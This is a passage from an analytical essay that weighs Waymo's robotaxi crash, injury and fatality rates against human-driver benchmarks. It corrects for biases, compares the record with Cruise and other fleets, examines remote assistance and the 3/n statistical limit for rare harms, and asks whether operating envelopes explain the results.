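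Jang found much the same for driverless cars from several companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of the total than they did among human drivers. The result for turning crashes is less secure because it depends on a language model's classifications, which can't be checked directly with the federal data. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position.

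The airbag data support the same conclusion and don't require interpreting written accounts. In crashes where any airbag deploys, a human driver's own vehicle has a deployed airbag about two thirds of the time, compared with about one sixth of the time for a Waymo. This would be expected if the fleet's remaining serious crashes mostly involve other cars running into it, since a front airbag normally protects people in the car that does the hitting.

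The Institute's figures show no increase in collisions in which others hit an automated car because it braked too abruptly, which is a worry among critics of cautious automated driving. Crash counts would include these collisions, but the sample is small, and a fleet that never brakes needlessly might have an even lower rate.

The two sources seem to conflict on cyclists, but the better evidence is Waymo's later count of nine injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 65. The Institute's rate for Waymo was 19% above the human rate, but that rate is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. The federal order also requires companies to report even very slight contact with cyclists, which is often missing from police data.

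In these results, Waymo's system rarely starts a crash but can do little to avoid being hit from behind. It improves on human drivers most in crashes that involve running off the road, hitting a fixed object or misjudging other traffic at a junction. These are ordinary hazards that a large fleet meets every day. A good record on them matters a great deal because it means fewer people are hurt, but it does little to answer the objection about rare, novel situations.

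### How much the known biases could matter

The Institute's data allow a rough estimate of the bias from empty cars. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and 25 of those caused only property damage. Of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo had passengers, 18 caused only property damage. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, about 29 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury, rather than 21. An increase of that size would reduce Waymo's headline figure from 82% to about 75%.

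Waymo replies that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good answer, because empty cars can explain some of the reduction in injuries but not the low number of collisions violent enough to set off an airbag.

Empty miles raise another problem because a taxi's miles are useful only when it carries a passenger. If Waymo drove nearly half its miles everywhere without a passenger, as it does in California, its fleet would have about 64% fewer injury crashes per mile of passenger travel than a private car that never drove empty, rather than 82% fewer. Waymo's advantage over taxis with human drivers would be larger, because they also drive empty. Teoh and colleagues point out that if robotaxis add enough traffic, the benefit to the public could shrink or reverse.

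With an injury rate 82% below the human one, Waymo's fleet would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaced before injuries went up. Waymo argues instead that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, which is the wrong calculation. However, a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a train journey replaces no human driving, so it adds some risk even if traffic increases only slightly. These objections concern the service's effect on a city and don't change the comparison of harm per mile.

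The fleet's cars are also newer than most. The Swiss Re study tested the effect of this by comparing Waymo with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Against these vehicles, the reduction in property damage claims was 86% instead of 88%, and the reduction in bodily injury claims was 90% instead of 92%. These changes imply that people in newer cars had about 15% to 20% fewer claims than human drivers overall. If the benchmark for injury crashes were 20% lower, Waymo's 82% reduction would fall to about 78%. Correcting for empty cars as well would leave a reduction of about 69%.

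Differences in road speed are harder to adjust for. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Both main sources leave freeways out of the human data, but they can't match the fleet's mix of streets exactly. In the Institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, while at least a fifth of the human crashes did. Slower roads should make crashes less severe, which would favour the fleet, but they also tend to have more junctions and parked cars, which may make crashes more frequent.

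Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can work out the net effect. A rough test that favors human drivers is to remove all their known crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph but keep the miles they drove there. The fleet would still have about 61% fewer crashes. Correcting for every difference in speed would be wrong, however, because when a robotaxi keeps to a limit that people usually exceed, the added safety comes from its driving rather than its location.

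Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. This is probably because the fleet does a larger share of its driving at night, which would bias the comparison against it. The software could also be worse in the dark. But even if the fleet drove the same share of its miles at night as people do, its crash rate would still be about 52% below the human rate in the dark and 74% below it in daylight.

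Weather hardly affects the comparison. Wet roads account for 3% of Waymo's crashes and 5% of the human ones in the Institute's data, and snow is rare in all of these cities. Even if Waymo had avoided wet roads altogether, removing every wet-road crash from the human record, but none of the miles, would reduce the fleet's advantage only from 68% to 67%. Waymo's two wet-road crashes are too few to show how well its cars handle rain, and the results don't show how they handle snow.

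The most serious objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog's headline on the Institute's study called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver does not make a driverless car "safe". They say it is legitimate to compare the cars both with how people actually drive and with how well people could drive. Waymo replies that it is asking how the fleet changes the present level of harm.

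Nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers directly because their mileage is unknown, but the Institute's data allow a rough estimate for a hypothetical driver who never causes a crash and is no better than average at avoiding other people's mistakes. The estimate assumes that exactly one driver is to blame for each crash. This driver would then have no single-vehicle crashes, half the usual number of two-vehicle crashes and about two thirds of the usual number of larger ones, for a total of 54% fewer crashes than the average driver. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer. If this assumption is roughly right, the fleet avoids some crashes that other people would have caused, as well as avoiding the mistakes of bad drivers.

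A careful human driver can avoid some of those crashes too, so the estimate doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than the best drivers. It suggests that removing drunk and distracted drivers from the benchmark would not erase the fleet's advantage. Professional drivers would be another useful standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services. For Waymo, it had only about a million driverless miles reported to the state regulator to use, and the company says public data still can't support a similar comparison for a wide range of crashes.

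The harm claim therefore holds on surface streets in the cities where Waymo has driven most. The fleet injures people less often per mile than average human drivers do, and the margin is too large for any of the measurable biases to explain. For injury crashes, a reduction of around 70% is more defensible than 82% because it allows for empty cars and newer vehicles. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, was more cautious in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The harm claim is weaker for minor crashes in San Francisco and for comparisons with careful drivers. It remains untested on freeways, which both main sources exclude.

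## Whether the envelope deserves the credit

Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the crash record doesn't show whether the envelope is the reason. Several other factors could also explain the difference. The cars carry costly sensors and detailed maps. The software is never drunk, tired or distracted, and it keeps to speed limits. Remote staff help in ambiguous situations. Waymo had also worked on the system for 11 years before it opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

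An envelope might reduce crashes by keeping cars on easy roads. Waymo's figures already account for most of that effect, because the human benchmark is matched to the places and types of road where the fleet drives. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, who thinks the comparison is still unfair because most of Waymo's miles are on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. He has a point, but even after a generous allowance for faster roads, the fleet has fewer than half as many crashes as the human benchmark.

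If the envelope explains the record, it probably does so by giving engineers a territory small enough to map, test and staff properly. That effect is much harder to separate from everything else Waymo does.

Waymo has tried to use simulation to hold the location constant. It reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for the human drivers. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, the software avoided or mitigated all except those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. The envelope can't explain that result, since the software and the human drivers were on the same roads. But the simulation included only crashes that a human had failed to avoid, so it couldn't reveal new ones that the software might cause.

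Driving style seems to matter too. Jang's study of crash types found that when two vehicles going straight on crossing roads collide, the driverless car has already stopped in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turns into another's path, the figures are 42% and 5%. Limiting where a car may drive doesn't make it stop before an impact.

### Cruise had an envelope too

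Cruise is the best test of whether an operating envelope is enough for safety. It ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, mostly on slow streets. Driverless cars in the city then drove more at night than during the day.

In 2023 Cruise reported that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in the city, 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 94% fewer in which they were the main contributor. The human figures came from leased ride-hail cars studied by researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech. Combining the two data sets gave a human crash rate of one every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million.

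In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover thought this crash rate was too high. The researchers who estimated it may have counted some crashes twice when two data sets didn't match exactly, and they chose the higher of two possible rates for the city. Chen and Shladover instead used Uber's reports to the state, and for the driverless cars they used state mileage data and federal crash reports. The two teams' estimates for San Francisco differ widely.

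| Who was driving | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 15.5 |
| Ride-hail drivers, Michigan data | 36.2 |
| Ride-hail drivers, Virginia Tech data | 50.5 |
| Ride-hail drivers, combined estimate used by Cruise | 64.9 |
| Waymo, driverless | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, from state mileage | 60.5 |
| Cruise, driverless, implied by its own comparison | 22.7 |

Depending on which rows you choose, Cruise's crash rate was about four times a human driver's or 65% lower. Neither extreme is credible. Uber's drivers probably don't report every scrape, while Cruise had to report any contact. Chen and Shladover's mileage for Cruise also looks incomplete, which would make Cruise's crash rate look too high. They had 0.73 million miles up to August 2023, although Cruise's own comparison already covered a million.

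In crash reports from San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 32 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They didn't have Cruise's mileage, so they didn't calculate a crash rate. But human drivers there had 2.40 such crashes per million miles, so Cruise would have needed over 13 million miles to match them, and about 20 million to match Waymo's rate in the city. Cruise stopped driving in October 2023, only months after publishing results for its first million miles, so it is very unlikely to have reached either figure. Police records in San Francisco miss many minor crashes, which weakens the comparison with human drivers but not the one with Waymo.

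Cruise's crashes don't appear to have resulted from driving on difficult roads. Of its 41 reportable driverless crashes in all cities, 36 were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 31 of Waymo's 64. The researchers thought Cruise's car was or might have been the main contributor in nine of its 41 crashes, compared with ten of 64 for Waymo, a difference too small to mean much.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit them. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software classified the event as a side collision and began to pull over without detecting that someone was underneath. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

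A driverless car should normally pull over after a collision. In this case, pulling over caused some of the harm, because the software had mistaken a very unusual crash for a common one. The crash happened on the kind of city street Cruise's envelope was written for, so checking the location, speed and weather would not have revealed a problem.

Before the end of the month, regulators had alleged that Cruise withheld important details, and the California DMV had withdrawn the company's permits. Cruise grounded its whole fleet, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned on 20 November, according to Fortune (2023). The company settled with the victim for roughly $10 million, California regulators fined it for not being fully truthful, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. The closure reflects how Cruise treated its regulators as much as how its cars drove. The crashes are better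 evidence, and they suggest that two companies can have very different results in the same city under broadly similar restrictions.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

More fleets would make a better test, but the evidence on them is thin. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in early February 2026 that Tesla had just paused its rides without a safety monitor on board. The article also cites an analysis suggesting that Tesla's robotaxis crashed three times as often as human drivers even with monitors. That figure comes from federal reports, which include contacts too slight for most people to report, so it exaggerates the gap unless the analysts filtered those out. It could also understate how often the software would crash on its own, because the monitors may have prevented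 some crashes.

Amazon's Zoox had 53 crashes in the sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, ten of them possibly serious enough to report to police. None of those ten happened in driverless operation, so they provide little evidence of how Zoox's cars behave when nobody is there to take over. In January 2026 a spokesman for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Zipper that there wasn't enough data on either Tesla's or Zoox's service to draw any conclusions.

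Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run robotaxis mainly in China. The US reporting order doesn't apply there, so their Chinese crashes are not in the federal files that most of the studies described so far use. Even with a company's total mileage and a list of incidents, researchers would need a consistent definition of a crash and a matching human benchmark to assess its safety record.

If a company reports crashes but not miles, researchers can still compare its mix of crashes with that of human drivers. Suppose single-vehicle crashes make up 12% of serious human crashes but only 4% of a fleet's. The fleet's crashes are then much less likely than human crashes to involve a car running off the road on its own. Jang applied this method to 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes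 count as reportable. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share.

Waymo accounts for 79% of those crashes, and the period ends before Tesla's service began. But Jang also reanalyzed the rear-end crashes without Waymo. The remaining cars, most of them Cruise's, hit the vehicle in front about one seventh as often as another vehicle hit them (the interval for this ratio is zero to 0.45). So Cruise's cars probably shared one of Waymo's main strengths, though their overall record was worse. Some of the benefit seems to come with automation regardless of who builds it, and the rest depends on the company.

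### What the remote staff contribute

When a Waymo encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, its software sends a question to a pool of staff. The system assigns the question to an available agent certified for that type, who looks at live images from the car's cameras. Some questions are trivial, such as whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software controls the car throughout and can accept, delay or reject the suggestion. The agent then returns to the pool. Waymo stresses that these people don't watch particular cars and cannot drive them.

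Much of what is public about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer should still be able to stop safely. Waymo wrote that answers usually take "a matter of seconds" and that its cars resolve the vast majority of questions before one arrives. It also described a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which it had never used outside training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

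None of the seven companies would say how often their cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said only that requests per mile had fallen materially. Cruise, by contrast, said in 2023 that its cars got remote help 2% to 4% of the time, or about once every four to five miles, as Gizmodo reported. It had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

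Waymo's staffing limits how much remote help its cars can receive. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, so there were at most 11 seconds of human attention for each mile. If the cars averaged 15 mph, a mile would take four minutes, and agents who never paused could have been helping for about 4% of the driving time. This rules out the idea that people in call centres are secretly driving the cars, but not reliance on the scale that Cruise admitted to.

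Even frequent remote help couldn't directly explain most of Waymo's low crash rate. Many of the crashes the fleet avoids would have been at intersections, where a driver may have only a second or two to react. An answer that takes several seconds would come too late, and Waymo says the requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions. Remote help could still prevent some crashes indirectly, for example by stopping a car from taking a bad path around roadworks.

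The human contribution is probably much larger in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones that matter for the rare-novelty objection. If a person in Arizona has to interpret every improvised roadblock, that person deserves part of the credit for a good record at roadblocks. The record also might not hold up when many cars suddenly need help at once.

Remote advice can also cause harm. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a case in which a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the Waymo incorrect information. The software is supposed to reject unsafe advice but didn't in this case. Cruise's internal investigation of its dragging case couldn't establish exactly what the remote staff had seen.

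Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, argues that companies can't claim their cars are safe without describing the "human babysitting" involved. Waymo replied to Zipper that an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, had audited its remote assistance and found it followed industry best practice. The auditors spent several days at one of the sites, reviewed the training and checked whether staff were giving advice or driving. The audit is a reasonable answer to anyone who suspects remote driving, but it doesn't answer Cummings, because a company could follow every recommended procedure and still need help every mile. The auditors' standard also comes from an industry consortium.

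It would help a great deal to know how many requests the cars make to remote staff per thousand miles, how often an answer changes what the car does, and what the car would have done without it. California's April 2026 rules may reveal some of this. They require companies to report mileage, system failures and immobilised vehicles, and they set standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

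### What happened when Waymo's envelope grew

Waymo's crash rate shows little sign of having risen as the company relaxed its operating limits, as it should have if narrow limits were holding the rate down. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's driverless mileage grew more than fourfold between 2023 and 2024, while its rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The fall could be chance, since the uncertainty interval for the change runs from a 62% decrease to a 19% increase, but a large rise in the underlying rate is unlikely.

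Atlanta is a harder test because it was a new city with its own road layouts. Waymo (2026) reported that in its first 5.4 million miles there, up to March 2026, the fleet had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These percentages make the cars look somewhat better than they are, because Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in Atlanta is over three times the one for Phoenix. The fleet's own injury rate is easier to interpret. By June, its rate in Atlanta was a little above its average for all five cities but below its rate in Los Angeles. Against the Phoenix benchmark, the fleet's injury crash rate in Atlanta would be 58% lower than that of human drivers.

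Austin's record looked doubtful when the fleet had driven very little there, but the fleet's injury rate is now lower there than in the other four cities. The human benchmark varies more than threefold across the five cities, while the fleet's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles. I'd expect this pattern if the result depended mainly on the driving system.

The most recent miles fit the same pattern. Subtracting Waymo's totals for March 2026 from those for June leaves about 28 injury crashes in the spring quarter, where human drivers would have had about 160.

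Waymo describes airport service as one of the more complex settings it has entered, but gives no separate crash rate for it. A problem at airports would barely change the overall rate. If airport trips made up 2% of the miles and had three times the crash rate of the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 4%. The published comparison also leaves out freeways and covers only five of the 13 areas that Waymo was serving in November.

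The expansion is weak as an experiment because Waymo chose where to go and when, and it improved its software along the way, so better driving could have hidden the effect of harder conditions. Waymo also mapped and tested each area before removing the driver. The expansion therefore shows that Waymo no longer needs a small territory to keep its crash rate low, but it doesn't show what would happen in a city the company hadn't mapped and tested first.

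### How far an old record carries into a new city

Insurers have to quantify this problem because they set a price before a fleet has driven in a new city. They usually use credibility theory, which combines a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. The weight on the customer's own record is Z = w / (w + K), where w is the amount of experience, here in miles, and K is the amount at which that record gets half the weight. K increases with the noise in individual records and decreases as the differences in underlying risk between customers grow.

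*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies this to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The crash reports cover any severity, regardless of fault, and are roughly ten times as frequent as liability claims. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46 on its own record, San Francisco 0.39, Los Angeles 0.32 and Austin 0.12. These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city would need around 500 million miles for its own record to get a weight of 0.90.

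Austin's observed rate was 10.2 crashes per million miles, and blending it with the average of 5.6 gives an estimate of 6.1. This treats most of Austin's apparent excess as noise, which is probably right. Jang had to divide the total mileage between cities using older shares, and Austin's mileage has since grown unusually fast, so its true rate was probably lower than 10.2.

For cities with no driverless miles, Jang trained a model to measure how closely one city resembles another in its roads, population and past crashes. The forecast for Boston would draw mostly on San Francisco's record, and the forecast for Denver on those of Austin and Phoenix. The forecasts are extremely wide, with a 95% interval for Miami of 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles.

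The central forecasts, which run from 0.7 to 1.2, also seem implausibly low, since the safest of the four existing cities had 2.9. The likely reason is that the formula for new cities omits the model's term for software version, which multiplies the rate about sixfold for the version behind nearly all the crashes. Restoring the term would raise the forecasts to between 4 and 7, in line with the existing cities, and would probably narrow the intervals.

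Jang also left out each city in turn and tried to predict its crash rate from the other three. Allowing cities to differ worked far better than assuming a single rate for all. But knowing which cities resembled each other gave no clear improvement over treating them as interchangeable, and simulations suggested that detecting an improvement would take about twelve cities. The case for envelopes assumes that a description of the conditions helps predict the risk. With four cities, nobody can yet show that this is true of crash rates.

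The spread between existing cities is a more useful guide. The highest rate in Jang's data is 3.5 times the lowest, so a forecast for a similar new city could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. If Waymo's average injury rate tripled to 2.0 per million miles, it would still be below the human benchmark in four of the five cities and about equal to it in Phoenix. The old record is therefore decent evidence that Waymo would do no worse than people in another warm American city. It is much weaker evidence for a city with regular snow, because none of the data come from one.

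### Necessary, sufficient or neither

An envelope is not enough to make a fleet safe. Cruise had one, and its cars crashed more often than Waymo's even though they drove on slower streets. It is harder to tell whether an envelope is necessary, because no company has run a driverless fleet without one. Waymo's expansion suggests that a mature system can do without narrow limits on roads, hours and speeds. The requirement to map and test a place first has never been lifted, and it may be the part of the envelope that contributes most to safety.

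Envelopes also have benefits that average crash rates don't measure. They let a company start where mistakes do less harm, and they let a regulator tighten limits without banning the fleet. Under its new rules, the California DMV can restrict a fleet's size, locations and speeds, or the weather it drives in, when public safety requires it.

The credit is just as hard to divide between the learned and hand-written parts of the driver. Learned networks do much of the perception and prediction, but people decide where the cars may go, how fast they may drive, and when they should call for help. A percentage for the learned share would mean little, because one short rule that caps the speed can override a network with billions of parameters. Crash reports describe what the car did but don't identify which component was responsible. The safety record covers the whole system, including the people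 on call, so we can't use it to judge how the learned parts would perform without the rest.

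## How much the miles driven say about deaths and other rare harms

Waymo's fleet has had about 183 injury crashes, enough to measure its injury rate fairly well. Human drivers on city streets are involved in roughly one fatal crash for every 170 that cause an injury, so a fleet can drive enough miles to measure its injury rate but too few to measure its death rate.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a particular kind of harm, and that this harm occurs at a steady average rate of r per mile. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, and the usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or 2.996. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. (The limit of 3.7 for Los Angeles and Atlanta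 was higher because it came from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end rather than 5% at the top.)

For 271.3 million miles, the limit is one event per 90 million miles, so a kind of disaster that has never happened to Waymo's fleet could still have a true rate that high. At the fleet's early 2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week, that rate would mean one disaster every five months. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving as far as the cars did then, would have one every three or four weeks.

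*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without killing anyone. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before it went on sale. Smith (2018) quoted the calculation to fellow safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, four days after an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

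Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, according to a RAND estimate cited in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 43. The difference of 11 is 1.6 times the standard deviation of the fleet's count, which is just enough for 95% confidence. According to the paper, RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based such estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. The paper proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

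In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to match the average human driver, which would take about 20 years at its rate then of 50,000 rides a week. By January 2026 Waymo was giving nine times as many rides, and it probably passed 300 million miles that August, but by then it had been involved in a fatal crash.

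Two papers from 1993 examined this problem for software that should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, such as an airliner's flight controls. They were *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is over 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli added that installing several separately written versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would first have to show that the versions fail independently, and that takes just as much testing.

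Littlewood and Strigini also gave the rule of thumb that someone who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. For a harm that Waymo's fleet has never caused, that means even odds of driving another 271 million miles without causing it. A fleet of 20,000 cars would drive that far in about ten weeks. Engineers usually know more about a system than its mileage, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, argues that miles should add to the confidence they already had rather than replace it.

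### The fatal crashes so far

At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding Tesla ran into a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists this as the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car.

The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September, and the Waymo was also empty. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025), said the car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

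A pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026 after an SUV struck him and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that the Waymo was in the opposite lane.

The Waymo isn't blamed in any of these accounts, and somebody else's driving seems to have caused each death. The accounts don't rule out that a better driver could have done something, and in the Tempe crash it would help to know how sharply the car braked. The number of deaths may have changed since. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported on 16 November that a crash involving two Waymos had left one person with life-threatening injuries.

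### Comparing deaths with the right human rate

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles that Waymo had driven by September 2025 by its two fatal crashes, which gives one for every 63.5 million miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so Waymo's rate looked about a quarter worse than average. Raifman told Zipper that this was "the most accurate measure of safety that we have". Counting deaths has some merit because they are hard to overlook, whereas Waymo's count of serious injuries depends on getting police reports. But the two rates are not directly comparable, because Waymo's counts fatal crashes and the national one counts deaths.

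The national figure counts people killed, whereas the Waymo figure counts its cars' involvements in fatal crashes. The San Francisco crash involved seven cars and killed one person. If people had been driving all seven, it would have counted as one death in the national figure but as seven involvements under the method used for Waymo.

RAND's calculation has a milder version of this problem. Driverless Future points out that it used deaths where it should have used fatal crashes, some of which kill several people. There were 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so the correction raises RAND's figure from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

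The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo had hardly driven. Teoh and colleagues provide a much closer match, using surface streets in four urban areas. Human drivers there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, which is 0.022 per million miles, or one for every 45 million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 2.8 fatal involvements over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. This puts Waymo's rate 29% below the human rate, whereas the national figure put it 26% above, though neither percentage means much. With an average of 2.8, a count of two or fewer would occur by chance 47% of the time.

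Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Waymo's known count for those miles is still two, because the Dallas crash came later and Dallas isn't one of the five areas in the mileage figure. That makes Waymo's rate 67% lower, with a 95% interval from 96% lower to 21% higher. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the evidence favours Waymo but isn't conclusive.

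The count of two could be incomplete, since Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately. But Waymo's total of three crashes with a serious injury or worse includes any deaths, so the count could have missed at most one unless a police report is missing. A third would put the rate at half the human rate, with an interval from 90% below the human rate to 47% above it.

The 3/n bound extends easily to records with some deaths. This table uses the human rate from Teoh and colleagues and shows how far a fleet would have to drive before it could show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher.

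| Fatal involvements | 95% upper limit on the average | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 million |
| 4 | 9.2 | 415 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 477 million |

Each fatal crash raises the target mileage. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have reached 286 million miles in late July 2026, and the Dallas crash on 7 August would then have raised the target to 352 million. By early December, the fleet would have driven about 360 million miles at the same pace, with three fatal involvements where human drivers would have had eight. If the person injured in Phoenix has died, Waymo's count goes up by two, because two of its cars were in the crash. The apparent reduction would then drop from 62% to 37%, a change that one crash couldn't cause if the fleet had driven enough miles.

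Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, told Zipper that the fleet had not yet driven far enough to support statistical claims about deaths alone. The company says it will publish a comparison once it calculates that the fleet has driven enough miles to detect a difference. If it follows that rule, it can't delay publication until the results look good.

Koopman puts the necessary distance at around 2 billion miles, but the right figure depends on how much safer the fleet really is. Human drivers would have about 44 involvements in fatal crashes over 2 billion miles. A fleet whose true rate was 40% lower would have about a four in five chance of showing a clear difference over that distance. If its true rate was 80% lower, it would have a slightly better chance after about 450 million miles. Waymo would need another eight years to reach 2 billion miles at its early 2026 pace, or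 about 15 months with 20,000 cars.

Waymo vehicles appear to have caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles, so the 3/n upper limit on the rate of deaths they cause is 1.1 per 100 million miles. This limit covers all kinds of fatal mistakes combined, including those nobody has imagined. It answers the rare-novelty objection only partly, because the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles includes blameless drivers. If half the drivers it counts were blameless, people cause fatal crashes at about the same rate as Waymo's upper limit.

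### Whether milder crashes can stand in for deaths

Waymo has had too few fatal crashes to confirm that they are as far below the human level as its more common crashes, but the count so far is compatible with that. Its injury and airbag crashes are 82% below the number expected of human drivers. The same reduction in fatal crashes would mean about 1.1 over 271.3 million miles, instead of six. Waymo had two, and an average of 1.1 produces two or more about 30% of the time.

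Inferring a drop in deaths from a drop in milder crashes works if the ratio of severe to mild crashes stays the same. That ratio is fairly steady among human drivers. In Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, 5% to 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or a death, and in Atlanta about 3% do. A measure that prevented a random 82% of crashes would leave these shares unchanged and prevent 82% of the deaths.

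The crashes Waymo's software prevents are disproportionately serious ones. Only three of its 183 injury crashes were serious, compared with about ten at the human ratio. One reason, as Waymo points out, is that its cars are designed to avoid speeding and drunk and distracted driving, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Another is that they carry fewer people. Koopman told Zipper he would expect a third as much harm to occupants as in regular taxis. He roughly estimates that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, while a taxi always carries its driver and has a passenger half the time.

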